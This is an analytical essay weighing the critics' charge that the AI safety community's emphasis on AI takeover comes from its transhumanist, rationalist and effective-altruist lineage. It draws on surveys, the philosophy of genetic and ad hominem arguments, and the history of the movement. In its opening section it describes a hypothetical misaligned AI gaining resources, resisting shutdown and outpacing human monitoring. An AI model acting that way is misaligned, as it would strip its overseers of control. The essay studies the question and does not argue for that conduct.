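# The charge that AI safety's focus on takeover comes from ideology and lineage

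## The charge, the critics and the community they criticise

Critics of the AI safety community charge that its worry about AI systems seizing control from humans comes more from ideology than from evidence, and that a community with different origins would worry about other things. The community is a network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations that formed around catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of it grew out of three overlapping movements: transhumanism, which holds that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits; the rationalist community, which gathered around the website LessWrong to study how to reason better; and effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good.

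### What AI takeover means

AI takeover is the outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not everyone dies. The usual account starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Developers shape a modern system by training and cannot simply write its goals down, so some mismatch is easy to imagine. On this account, the mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one might try to gain money and computing power and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because these would help it achieve almost any goal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a faster version, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build much stronger successors before humans understand them. If those successors were misaligned, people would have less chance of monitoring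 or containing them.

Whether a takeover would kill people is a separate question. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, in expectation, and cause human extinction about a quarter of the time. One survey respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but still saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power.

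One other worry about AI is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen. Another is concentration of power, in which a government or a company uses obedient AI systems to make its own rule permanent. Safety researchers often call this "AI-enabled human takeover", an unhelpful name, since it is humans who take over. A third is present harms, which deployed systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of badly paid data workers. The research and advocacy field of AI ethics centres on these. AI takeover differs from misuse and concentration of power because it could happen without any human wanting it, and from present harms because it has not happened.

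An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Takeover, misuse and concentration of power could each pose such a risk, so a reason to care about existential risk in general is not by itself a reason to single out takeover.

### How far the emphasis is real

Before asking where the takeover emphasis comes from, one should check that it exists. "Emphasis" here means giving misaligned takeover more weight than misuse, concentration of power or present harms, either by considering it more probable or by giving it more attention or money. People can easily do one without the other. Someone who thinks takeover no more likely than an AI-driven war might still spend a career on it because so few others do. It's also possible to consider takeover the most likely catastrophe and judge that enough people are already working on it.

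The best-known probability estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Of that roughly 17 per cent, about ten percentage points came from unaligned AI and three from engineered pandemics, according to a critical review by Fodor (2020). Unaligned AI thus made up some 60 per cent of Ord's total. He reached this estimate despite, or perhaps because of, how little anyone knew. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he did not know what form such a system would take, when it would arrive or how its values might go wrong. The figures are one influential person's judgement from six years ago, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own warning that they should convey "the right order of magnitude" and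 no more.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked the field itself. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied; the results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then spread probability over the ways it might have happened. Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned systems:

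- A single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Training accidentally produces many influence-seeking systems, which later fail catastrophically and leave humans extinct or powerless.
- Systems chase easy-to-measure targets in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.

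The other two were war and deliberate misuse, and there was a box for anything else.

The median answer for each named scenario fell between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for the "other" box was 20 per cent. When the researchers summed each person's three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50 per cent. That is a lot for one family of scenarios, but it includes the mildest case, which is a takeover only on a generous reading. Estimates also varied very widely, with every scenario getting 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario.

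Attention was much more lopsided. Clarke and colleagues observed that most of the community's discussion of existential risk from AI concerned misaligned systems taking control, and that the *Superintelligence* scenario had received far more scrutiny than other scenarios with a similar median probability. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. This admission from inside the community is about as good as evidence for a takeover emphasis gets, because it shows that people were studying one scenario out of proportion to how likely they thought it was.

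The way the field defines itself fits with this. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple idea that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. The organisers did not split that estimate by cause, but they did ask whether the community should put more or less effort into each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. That negative score came mostly from respondents who expected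 human-level AI after 2032, while those with shorter timelines leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover.

Respondents answered a question about the next unit of effort, so their answers cannot show how much effort takeover already receives. A slight preference for less is what we would expect from people who think takeover has already had most of the effort. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had circulated memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser granted part of this but thought the effect was modest. The survey is therefore poor evidence about safety researchers at large. Still, critics who picture a community unable to think about anything else have to explain why a group chosen for its agreement with the community's core wanted to shift effort away from misaligned takeover.

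The evidence shows that the AI safety community does emphasise takeover, though this is clearer in the attention it gives takeover than in the probability it assigns to it. Some of its own members challenge that emphasis. Ord's list and the 2021 survey compare takeover only with other catastrophes. Neither includes present harms as something else people could spend their time on, and AI-ethics scholars would say this omission is what they are criticising.

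### Who the critics are

AI-ethics scholars mostly object that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and an angry response from researchers, who said it gave speculative risks disproportionate attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Some AI-ethics work now also makes the ancestry argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates it against the AI safety movement by name, and adds that the humanity whose future the movement hopes to liberate does not in practice include Black and marginalised people.

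The ancestry argument comes mainly from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven ideologies they regard as one bundle. Gebru belongs to both groups. Time describes her research institute, DAIR, as working on the tech industry's dependence on poorly paid workers and on the ideological roots of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the pair's thesis that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

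Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how social settings shape technical knowledge, tend to take a calmer tone. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the AI safety community as an epistemic community, a network with shared values and methods for producing knowledge, and study how its ideas spread. In a talk abstract for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Ahmed describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims" and says that understanding it is crucial to evaluating those claims. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, make the related argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

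### The seven ideologies

Torres describes the members of the bundle in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which is hostile to the label, also defines them, and the two sets of definitions agree fairly well.

- Transhumanism: people should develop and use technologies that enhance them, for anything from indefinite lifespans to new senses.
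- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create or become new kinds of "posthuman" mind. Organised transhumanism went by this name in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, perhaps through runaway self-improvement.
- Cosmism: humans will merge with technology, upload their minds and remake the universe.
- Rationalism: the movement for better reasoning around LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
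- Effective altruism: in a definition by its co-founder William MacAskill, which *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes, the use of "evidence and careful reasoning" to do the most good with given resources.
- Longtermism: again from MacAskill, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

The seven ideologies overlap. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations of transhumanism, and concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct; Asterisk treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for it. The Truthdig essay also defines membership loosely, counting anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList". That includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run companies that build AI.

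### What the two camps accuse each other of

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the accusations that AI ethics and what they call Alignment, roughly the AI safety community, make against each other. They present both camps as stereotypes and insist that the stereotypes mislead. The paper is a very useful inventory, but readers cannot trace every accusation to a speaker because they withhold some of their references to protect individuals.

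The Ethics camp accuses Alignment of relying on bad evidence, including unsupported probabilities of catastrophe and faulty analogies with nuclear weapons, and of failing to explain how AI would actually pose an existential risk. It also accuses Alignment of being a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent secular backgrounds, who miss what people unlike them would notice. It questions Alignment's motives, arguing that algorithmic harms fall mainly on minorities, so elites worry about the one AI disaster that would reach them too. Its criticism of motives also includes TESCREAL and conflicts of interest among political advisers. The camp also objects to Alignment drawing money and attention away from current harms, and to its contempt, as when people in Alignment dismiss those harms as "pet issues".

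Alignment replies that Ethics dismisses uncontrollable AI with insults such as "fearmongering" and "pseudo-religious" rather than sound arguments. Its members complain that phrases like "spicy autocorrect" avoid the question of whether language models could become the basis of autonomous agents, and that people who raise the concern in good faith suffer professionally for it. They say the TESCREAL accusation conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

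Ancestry is only one item in this long list, and Bristow and colleagues doubt that it is the root of the dispute. They suggest that one root difference is how likely each camp thinks out-of-control AI is. The Alignment camp expects that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while the Ethics camp puts the chance in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. This seems right, and it explains much of the hostility. Anyone who is sure that a danger is imaginary will look for some other reason why intelligent people fear it, and ideology is the obvious candidate. But Bristow and colleagues also allow that differences in background and privilege may partly drive the camps' differing values, so the question of ancestry remains open.

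They also suggest handling it by separating the idea of making AI safe from a particular version of that idea, which has a fixed view of AGI's place in human history. A critic can then reject that version without rejecting AI safety itself. They note that the TESCREAL critics themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how far AI developers and researchers endorse the bundle.

### From ancestry to emphasis

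Most of these critics do not attack the fear of takeover in particular. Gebru and Torres criticise the drive to build AGI, and *Whose Safety?* criticises the safety movement as a whole. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in a large survey of AI researchers and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the researchers who ran the survey asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would come. A detailed takeover scenario would partly answer this objection to vagueness.

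Torres comes nearest to the narrower charge by calling longtermism a major reason for alarm about AGI that might turn on its creators. But in the same essay Torres traces the "accelerationists", who think the danger is small and want to build faster, to the same bundle of ideologies. A shared ancestry that produces both alarm and enthusiasm cannot by itself explain the alarm, so some later factor must also be involved.

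The charge is therefore best read as a chain of claims, of which most critics make only some. What they say is often about existential risk or AGI, so applying it to takeover is an inference.

1. Ancestry: the people who built AI safety came out of the transhumanist, rationalist and effective-altruist movements. Mailing lists, founding papers and records of early donations can confirm or refute this.
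2. Inherited ideas: they brought along a picture of intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could possess in superhuman amounts, and takeover looks plausible because of that picture. The test is whether the argument for takeover still works without it.
3. Values: they care about the vast number of people who might live in the far future, so losing that future outweighs nearly everything else. If so, one has to ask why these values favour takeover over an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship. Influence may also run in the other direction, since *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that longtermists increasingly use existential risk to support longtermism, and that many name AI as its leading source.
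4. Institutions: funders, career advisers, forums and prizes attract people who share the worry and reward them for it. Evidence about who gets money and jobs, and about how the community treats dissenters, bears on this.
5. Interests: AI companies gain when people believe their products could become all-powerful, and help to keep the worry alive. Here the record of what companies say, fund and lobby for is what counts.
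6. Emphasis: as a result, the community gives takeover more weight than the evidence warrants. The first five claims could all be true and this one false, because it depends on how strong the evidence for takeover is, and the history of the people who hold the view cannot settle that.

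## When a belief's origins count against it

People regularly discount beliefs because of their origins, and often they are right to. For example, few buyers give much weight to a salesman's opinion of the car he is selling. Whether AI safety's origins count against its worry about takeover depends on when this kind of discounting is fair and how much doubt it can justify.

### The genetic fallacy

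The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, accepts that a claim's history may be informative and objects only to treating it as decisive. In a common example, the chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. As Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out, the dream is evidence neither for nor against the ring structure, which chemists had to test. Similarly, a worry that started on a transhumanist mailing list could turn out to be right.

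Chemists could test Kekulé's idea, though, while no test can settle whether AI systems will one day take over. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) argues that origins matter in cases like this. Its example is the theory that people believe in gods because the human mind is too quick to detect agents behind events. Conclusive evidence for God would make that psychological explanation irrelevant, but there is no such evidence, so the explanation is relevant.

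This seems right, but it supports less than critics of a belief usually want. Suppose I think there is a burglar downstairs, then realise that I would have thought so in any old house that creaks at night. I should go back to the chance of burglary I would have accepted before I heard the noise, rather than conclude that the house is empty.

### Attacking the person

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by pointing to something about the person who makes it. Introductory logic books treat it as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton holds in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2008) that character, motives and conduct are sometimes relevant to the issue. His *Ad Hominem Arguments* distinguishes five types, three of which matter most here.

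An abusive ad hominem attacks someone's character or trustworthiness, as when a critic calls people who fear AI takeover cultists. A circumstantial one alleges that a person's argument clashes with their actions, affiliations or earlier commitments. A bias ad hominem alleges that the person has something to gain or cannot weigh the evidence fairly. Authors use these labels differently. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, notes that textbooks typically count allegations of self-interest and dogmatic bias as circumstantial, so two people who complain of a "circumstantial ad hominem" may mean different things.

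*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a parent who tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that she smokes herself. The child would be wrong to conclude that her argument is worthless, because she may have good evidence about diseased lungs. He can reasonably doubt her sincerity, though she may answer that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive. Similarly, when someone warns of AI takeover while working for a company that builds AI, a critic can fairly ask whether he believes his own warning, but cannot infer that there is no danger. The employee might answer that less careful people would otherwise build AI, and the critic would then have to decide whether that is a good answer or an excuse.

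The alleged inconsistency also has to be real. In another of Walton's examples, a critic accuses a hunter of barbarity for killing animals for sport, and the hunter asks why the critic eats meat. Walton quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan's reply that the parallel would hold only for someone who "turns butcher for amusement". Similarly, it is consistent to want a powerful technology that works as intended and to fear one that does not, though critics sometimes find it suspicious that the same movement dreamed of superhuman AI and now fears it.

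To evaluate a personal attack, Walton asks how well the evidence supports the allegation, whether character is relevant to the discussion, and how strong the conclusion is. The last question usually matters most, because an attack often justifies giving a speaker's word less weight without justifying the conclusion that her claim is false. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, similarly finds no logical mistake in an attack that raises only a presumptive and provisional doubt. Lumer, in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, tests Walton's method by whether it helps people reach justified opinions, and finds weaknesses. Working out how much less weight to give also requires some arithmetic, which the method does not provide.

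A harsher attack tries to exclude someone from the discussion. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines the claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to hold a view or make a criticism. The complaint that AI safety is a narrow group of privileged men can be an attack of this kind. It can also mean that such a group will overlook evidence others would notice, and only this second version gives a reason to think the group is wrong.

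### When an allegation of bias is fair

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He thought evidence of bias was legitimate to use and among the easier kinds for an outsider to get. If she has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the second more. A biased expert need not be lying, since interests can also distort sincere opinions.

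Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might exist because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows the figures should give less weight to a favourable company-sponsored report, though she can't tell from them whether any particular drug works.

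Goldman worried more about bias that affects a whole field, because an outsider who consults a second expert will meet the same bias. A field may exclude people with certain viewpoints and so miss relevant evidence, or its members may exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. Critics accuse AI safety of both.

But Goldman also noted that both experts in a dispute often have interests that compromise them. AI-ethics researchers compete for funding and attention too, and a critic who has built a career on opposing AI safety stands to lose professionally if she changes her mind. An allegation of bias helps a layperson choose between two sides only if they really differ in how biased they are, so the layperson needs to examine both.

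### Three ways to call a belief ideological

Critics who call the takeover emphasis ideological could mean several things. The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished these meanings in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton (1994) reprints in *Ideology*. In a purely descriptive sense, every group has an ideology, since every group has beliefs and attitudes. In the critical sense, beliefs are ideological because they are poorly supported, because of the function they serve, or because of their origin.

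Geuss gives several examples of defective support. People may present a value judgement as a fact. They may mistake something humans do for a natural process outside human control. Describing AGI as something that "arrives" comes close to this. Or they may mistake one group's interest for everyone's, as *Whose Safety?* alleges of the AI safety movement. If critics can show such a defect, they have found something wrong with the belief itself.

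A belief is ideological by function when it supports unjust power. Geuss distinguishes supporting power from justifying it. If people believe their rulers are too ruthless to resist, that belief helps keep the rulers in place but hardly justifies their rule. The claim that takeover warnings serve AI companies is about the warnings' function, so takeover could still be likely even if the claim is entirely true. Geuss asks why a bad function should make a belief a delusion, and answers that the belief counts as one only if people hold it because they don't know its function and would drop it if they did.

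The third sense concerns a belief's origin, and most of the ancestry argument belongs here. Some Marxist writers traced beliefs to the social position of the people who held them. Geuss thought that an unsavoury history should make us "very suspicious" of a belief and lead us to examine it with more than our usual care, but that it gives no good grounds for rejecting it. He allowed one possible exception, though he was unsure whether such cases exist. People might hold a belief solely from motives they could not admit to themselves, and see no reason to go on believing it once they recognised those motives. To use this exception, a critic would have to show that safety researchers have no reason to fear takeover apart from, say, a disguised religious longing, which is hard to show because they publish their reasons.

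Geuss also summarised what the Frankfurt School, a Marxist-influenced tradition, meant by criticising ideology. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes him as writing that such critics attack an outlook "for being false, for being a form of delusion", and not for being nasty or immoral. By that standard, critics who traced AI safety to something repellent would still have to show that its outlook is false.

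### True beliefs have social causes too

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor set out four requirements for the sociology of science, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true beliefs as well as false ones, use "the same types of cause" for both (the symmetry principle), and be willing to apply their explanations to sociology itself. The symmetry principle became a foundation of science and technology studies, though Nerlich (2021) writes in a blog post that she has never quite understood it.

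The principle guards against the common habit of explaining mistaken science by politics and correct science by the evidence. Climate scientists have teachers, grants and conferences, and reputations to protect, and they are right that the planet is warming. So a critic who finds patrons, mentors and social pressure behind the fear of AI takeover has found what she would also find behind a well-founded belief. Bloor's last requirement applies to her too, because her scepticism has its own social history.

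Social causes can affect how reliable a belief is. One institution may reward people who find errors in its favourite theory, while another stops inviting them to conferences. Both are social causes, but only the first makes the resulting beliefs more reliable. Goldman considers an extreme view on which scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with one another and never reflect nature. If that were true, agreement between scientists would be worthless as evidence. Bloor's principle does not require this view, since he expected social causes to operate alongside others. Critics need to show that the particular causes at work in AI safety would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true.

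### Five witnesses

Suppose that a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five witnesses then assert it, and each is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, each independent witness doubles the odds. Five of them multiply the odds by 32, giving odds of 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78 per cent.

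If four of the five witnesses are only repeating the first, their agreement adds no evidence, so the odds double only once. If all five would have made the claim whether it was true or false, their testimony does not change the odds.

| How the witnesses came to agree | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 32 to 9 | about 78% |
| All five repeat one source | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
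| All five would assert it either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Goldman proves the general point. Call the claim H, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. The weight of their agreement is then:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor is the weight of the first expert, X, alone, and the second is what the other expert, Y, adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only some of the time, for example by adopting X's view 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false.

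Real communities fall somewhere in between. If each of the four later witnesses were 1.2 times as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, the probability would be about 32 per cent. Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add evidence. She can reach the conclusion by a separate route, or she can examine the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find none that succeed. So a researcher who was persuaded by reading Bostrom can still add evidence if she would have noticed had he been wrong. Surveys of experts outside the community are useful for the same reason.

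Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. People also choose whom to follow, and if careful people with many possible teachers keep choosing the same one, their choice is some evidence that the teacher is good. This would weaken the critics' case against a community of followers, though less so if people mostly joined because they already liked the conclusion.

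Even in the worst case in the table, the probability only falls back to 10 per cent. It would go lower only if the witnesses were more likely to assert the claim when it is false than when it is true. Someone who had reached 78 per cent on their word would only be giving up support she should not have had, though such a large drop might feel like a refutation. This assumes that the 10 per cent was estimated without the witnesses' help. If she got it from the same five people, she needs to rethink that as well.

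The calculation applies to testimony, where we believe something because someone else believes it, and not to arguments we can check for ourselves. The LessWrong post *Argument Screens Off Authority* makes the related point that once we have examined an argument, the standing of the person who gave it matters much less. In the case of takeover, anyone can ask whether an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and the answer does not depend on who first asked.

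But few people can check everything. Goldman separates statements that a layperson can assess from those that only specialists can, and the case for takeover risk contains both. Ord's 10 per cent estimate is mostly testimony, because no one can reproduce it by calculation, so his background matters a good deal to how far we should rely on it. Goldman thought that a record of past success may be the layperson's best guide to an expert. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, so a layperson would have to look at how well people predicted smaller developments along the way. A community's history can also influence which arguments its members make. This does not weaken the arguments they do make, so the remedy is to look for the missing ones.

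### Three questions for every link

Each link in the chain from ancestry to emphasis should therefore face the same questions.

1. Is it factually right? A claim about who influenced or paid whom needs documents, and a resemblance between two sets of ideas does not prove that one came from the other.
2. Does it affect reliability? A shared origin matters if it made people likely to fear takeover whether or not the danger was real, or unlikely to notice objections. If they would have changed their minds on good evidence, it matters much less.
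3. Does it bear on probability or only on priorities? Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may devote her career to a danger she considers unlikely. A critic who rejects her values has a reason to spend money differently, but no reason to think an AI takeover any less likely than she does.

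## The line of descent from transhumanism to AI safety

The claim that AI safety came out of transhumanism is unusually easy to check, because the people involved wrote constantly and many of their mailing lists are archived. The claim is largely true of the field's founders but less true of effective altruism. Even where it is true, it explains less about the fear of AI takeover than one might expect.

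### From the Extropians to Oxford

In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier begin the modern history of transhumanism with J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two British scientists of the 1920s who thought that transforming humanity required abolishing capitalism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Over the following decades, the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States and its politics from socialism to liberalism, and it came to rely on computing and AI as well as biology.

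The branch that leads to AI safety began in 1988, when Max More and a fellow student in California started the magazine *Extropy*. They also founded the Extropy Institute and helped run an email list, Extropians, where transhumanists from many countries met. The Extropians' politics were libertarian. Most wanted private contracts to replace the state entirely, and some planned communities at sea or in space. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than anyone to make AI takeover a subject of study, both belonged to this early movement.

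In 1998 a group of Extropians that included Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted academic respectability and room for people who were not libertarians. Bostrom and others already discussed human extinction in the *Transhumanist FAQ* of 1999. As Bell and Taillandier summarise the argument, people learn to cope with wars and natural disasters by trial and error, but a disaster caused by AI or nanotechnology might leave nobody to learn from it.

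Yudkowsky took longer to worry about AI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes him writing in 2000 that the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, is "a good thing" and that people should help bring it about. That year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superhuman AI soon. In blog posts in 2008, he recalled assuming that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. If that were true, people would not need to give such a machine good goals.

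He then gave up the assumption. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treats a machine's goals as something its designers must get right, and by the middle of the decade risk was the institute's main concern. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

Yudkowsky was already a committed transhumanist when he worried least about AI, which counts against the claim that transhumanism made him afraid. If anything, his background inclined him to expect a good outcome. A critic might answer that the new belief suited him too, since it made his own work enormously important, and that recollections written years later are not the best evidence of why someone changed his mind. But the reason he gave concerns whether intelligence brings good goals with it, and other people can assess that without trusting his memory.

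Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" followed in 2002. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association published and which had started life as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The content was transhumanist as well. Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds:

- Bangs: a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- Crunches: humanity survives but never manages to become posthuman.
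- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what would be possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses nearly everything we value.

Three of the four make sense only to someone who thinks humanity should become posthuman, or at least have the option. Critics are therefore right that existential risk began as a transhumanist concept, though the definition safety researchers commonly use today does not require a posthuman future.

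The same paper is poor evidence that transhumanism leads people to put AI takeover first. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he warned that the ranking was only a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of the last was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. So in 2002 a leading transhumanist, writing for other transhumanists, considered misuse of nanotechnology a more likely cause of extinction than a misaligned machine.

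In 2005 Bostrom became director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where, from 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong in 2009. The same few people connect the Extropians, the Singularity Institute, the Oxford institute and the rationalist community.

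Effective altruism had a different start. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund to found the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Both organisations mainly aimed to help poor people. Effective altruism later merged with rationalism, and Torres presents that merger as its origin when they write in Truthdig that one could see effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics.

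The communities did merge, with effective altruists in Oxford working alongside Bostrom's institute and many rationalists joining them. But in 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors. By 2016 he was presenting AI risk as an important philanthropic opportunity in an essay. Bell and Taillandier list that essay, along with later books by MacAskill and Ord, among the works that drew on Bostrom to make existential risk a major cause. Karnofsky may have changed his mind because the arguments persuaded him or because he spent four years among people who believed them, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

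### What Gebru and Torres set out to explain

In their TESCREAL paper, which existed in draft in 2023 and appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI, not what lies behind the fear of AI. According to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on primary sources by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on financial connections between organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the seven ideologies form one bundle, which descends from eugenics through transhumanism and drives the race.

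Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as a unit. The ideologies have common roots and overlapping members. They share an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's final fate, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find the same discriminatory attitudes throughout, and point to the influence of the billionaires who subscribe to some part of the bundle. They discuss fear of AI mainly under eschatology, where they call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

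This method is good at finding connections but weaker at showing that the ideologies drive anything, because starting with a movement's leading figures tends to turn up its most ideological members. It also doesn't show how many people pursue AGI without these beliefs. Gebru and Torres accept that some do, Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google are after profit, and Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, notes in Asterisk that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. The thesis is better supported for the early years, before there was much money to be made. Religion News Service reports that Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

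Torres's Truthdig essay argues that the bundle explains the "dire warnings" of extinction as well as the race to build AGI. On this account, believers first expected AGI to create a posthuman utopia. Then, "as the AGI finish line got closer", some began to worry that it might turn on its creators, and longtermism made the possible loss look astronomical.

The middle step of Torres's sequence has the wrong timing for the founders of AI safety. Yudkowsky changed his mind around 2001 and Bostrom published in 2002, when no one could have thought AGI was near. The sequence better fits some of the people who became alarmed after ChatGPT. The essay also credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety, although the word "longtermism" dates only from about 2017. Bostrom had made the underlying argument about the vast number of possible future people in 2003, so this objection is partly about names,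 but Yudkowsky's institute was working on friendly AI even before that.

### How historians describe transhumanism

Taillandier has studied post-war transhumanism more closely than most participants in this dispute, and her work supports the critics' claim about descent much more than their idea of a single bundle. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) is named after an essay that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. In it, Taillandier examines projects for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, mostly in American sources from the 1960s onwards, and identifies three ideas of the posthuman future. In the Promethean version, individuals remake themselves without limit. In the spontaneous version, the market organises knowledge and progress needs no planner. In the scalar version, someone rationally adds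 up everyone's interests over the very long term.

She describes these ideas as partly conflicting. Someone who trusts the market to produce the future has little reason to want an authority that can halt a dangerous technology, but someone who adds up interests over a million years might want one very much. Her other 2021 essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, follows transhumanist visions from utopias to warnings of catastrophe, and treats the reduction of existential risk as one of several changing stories about the posthuman.

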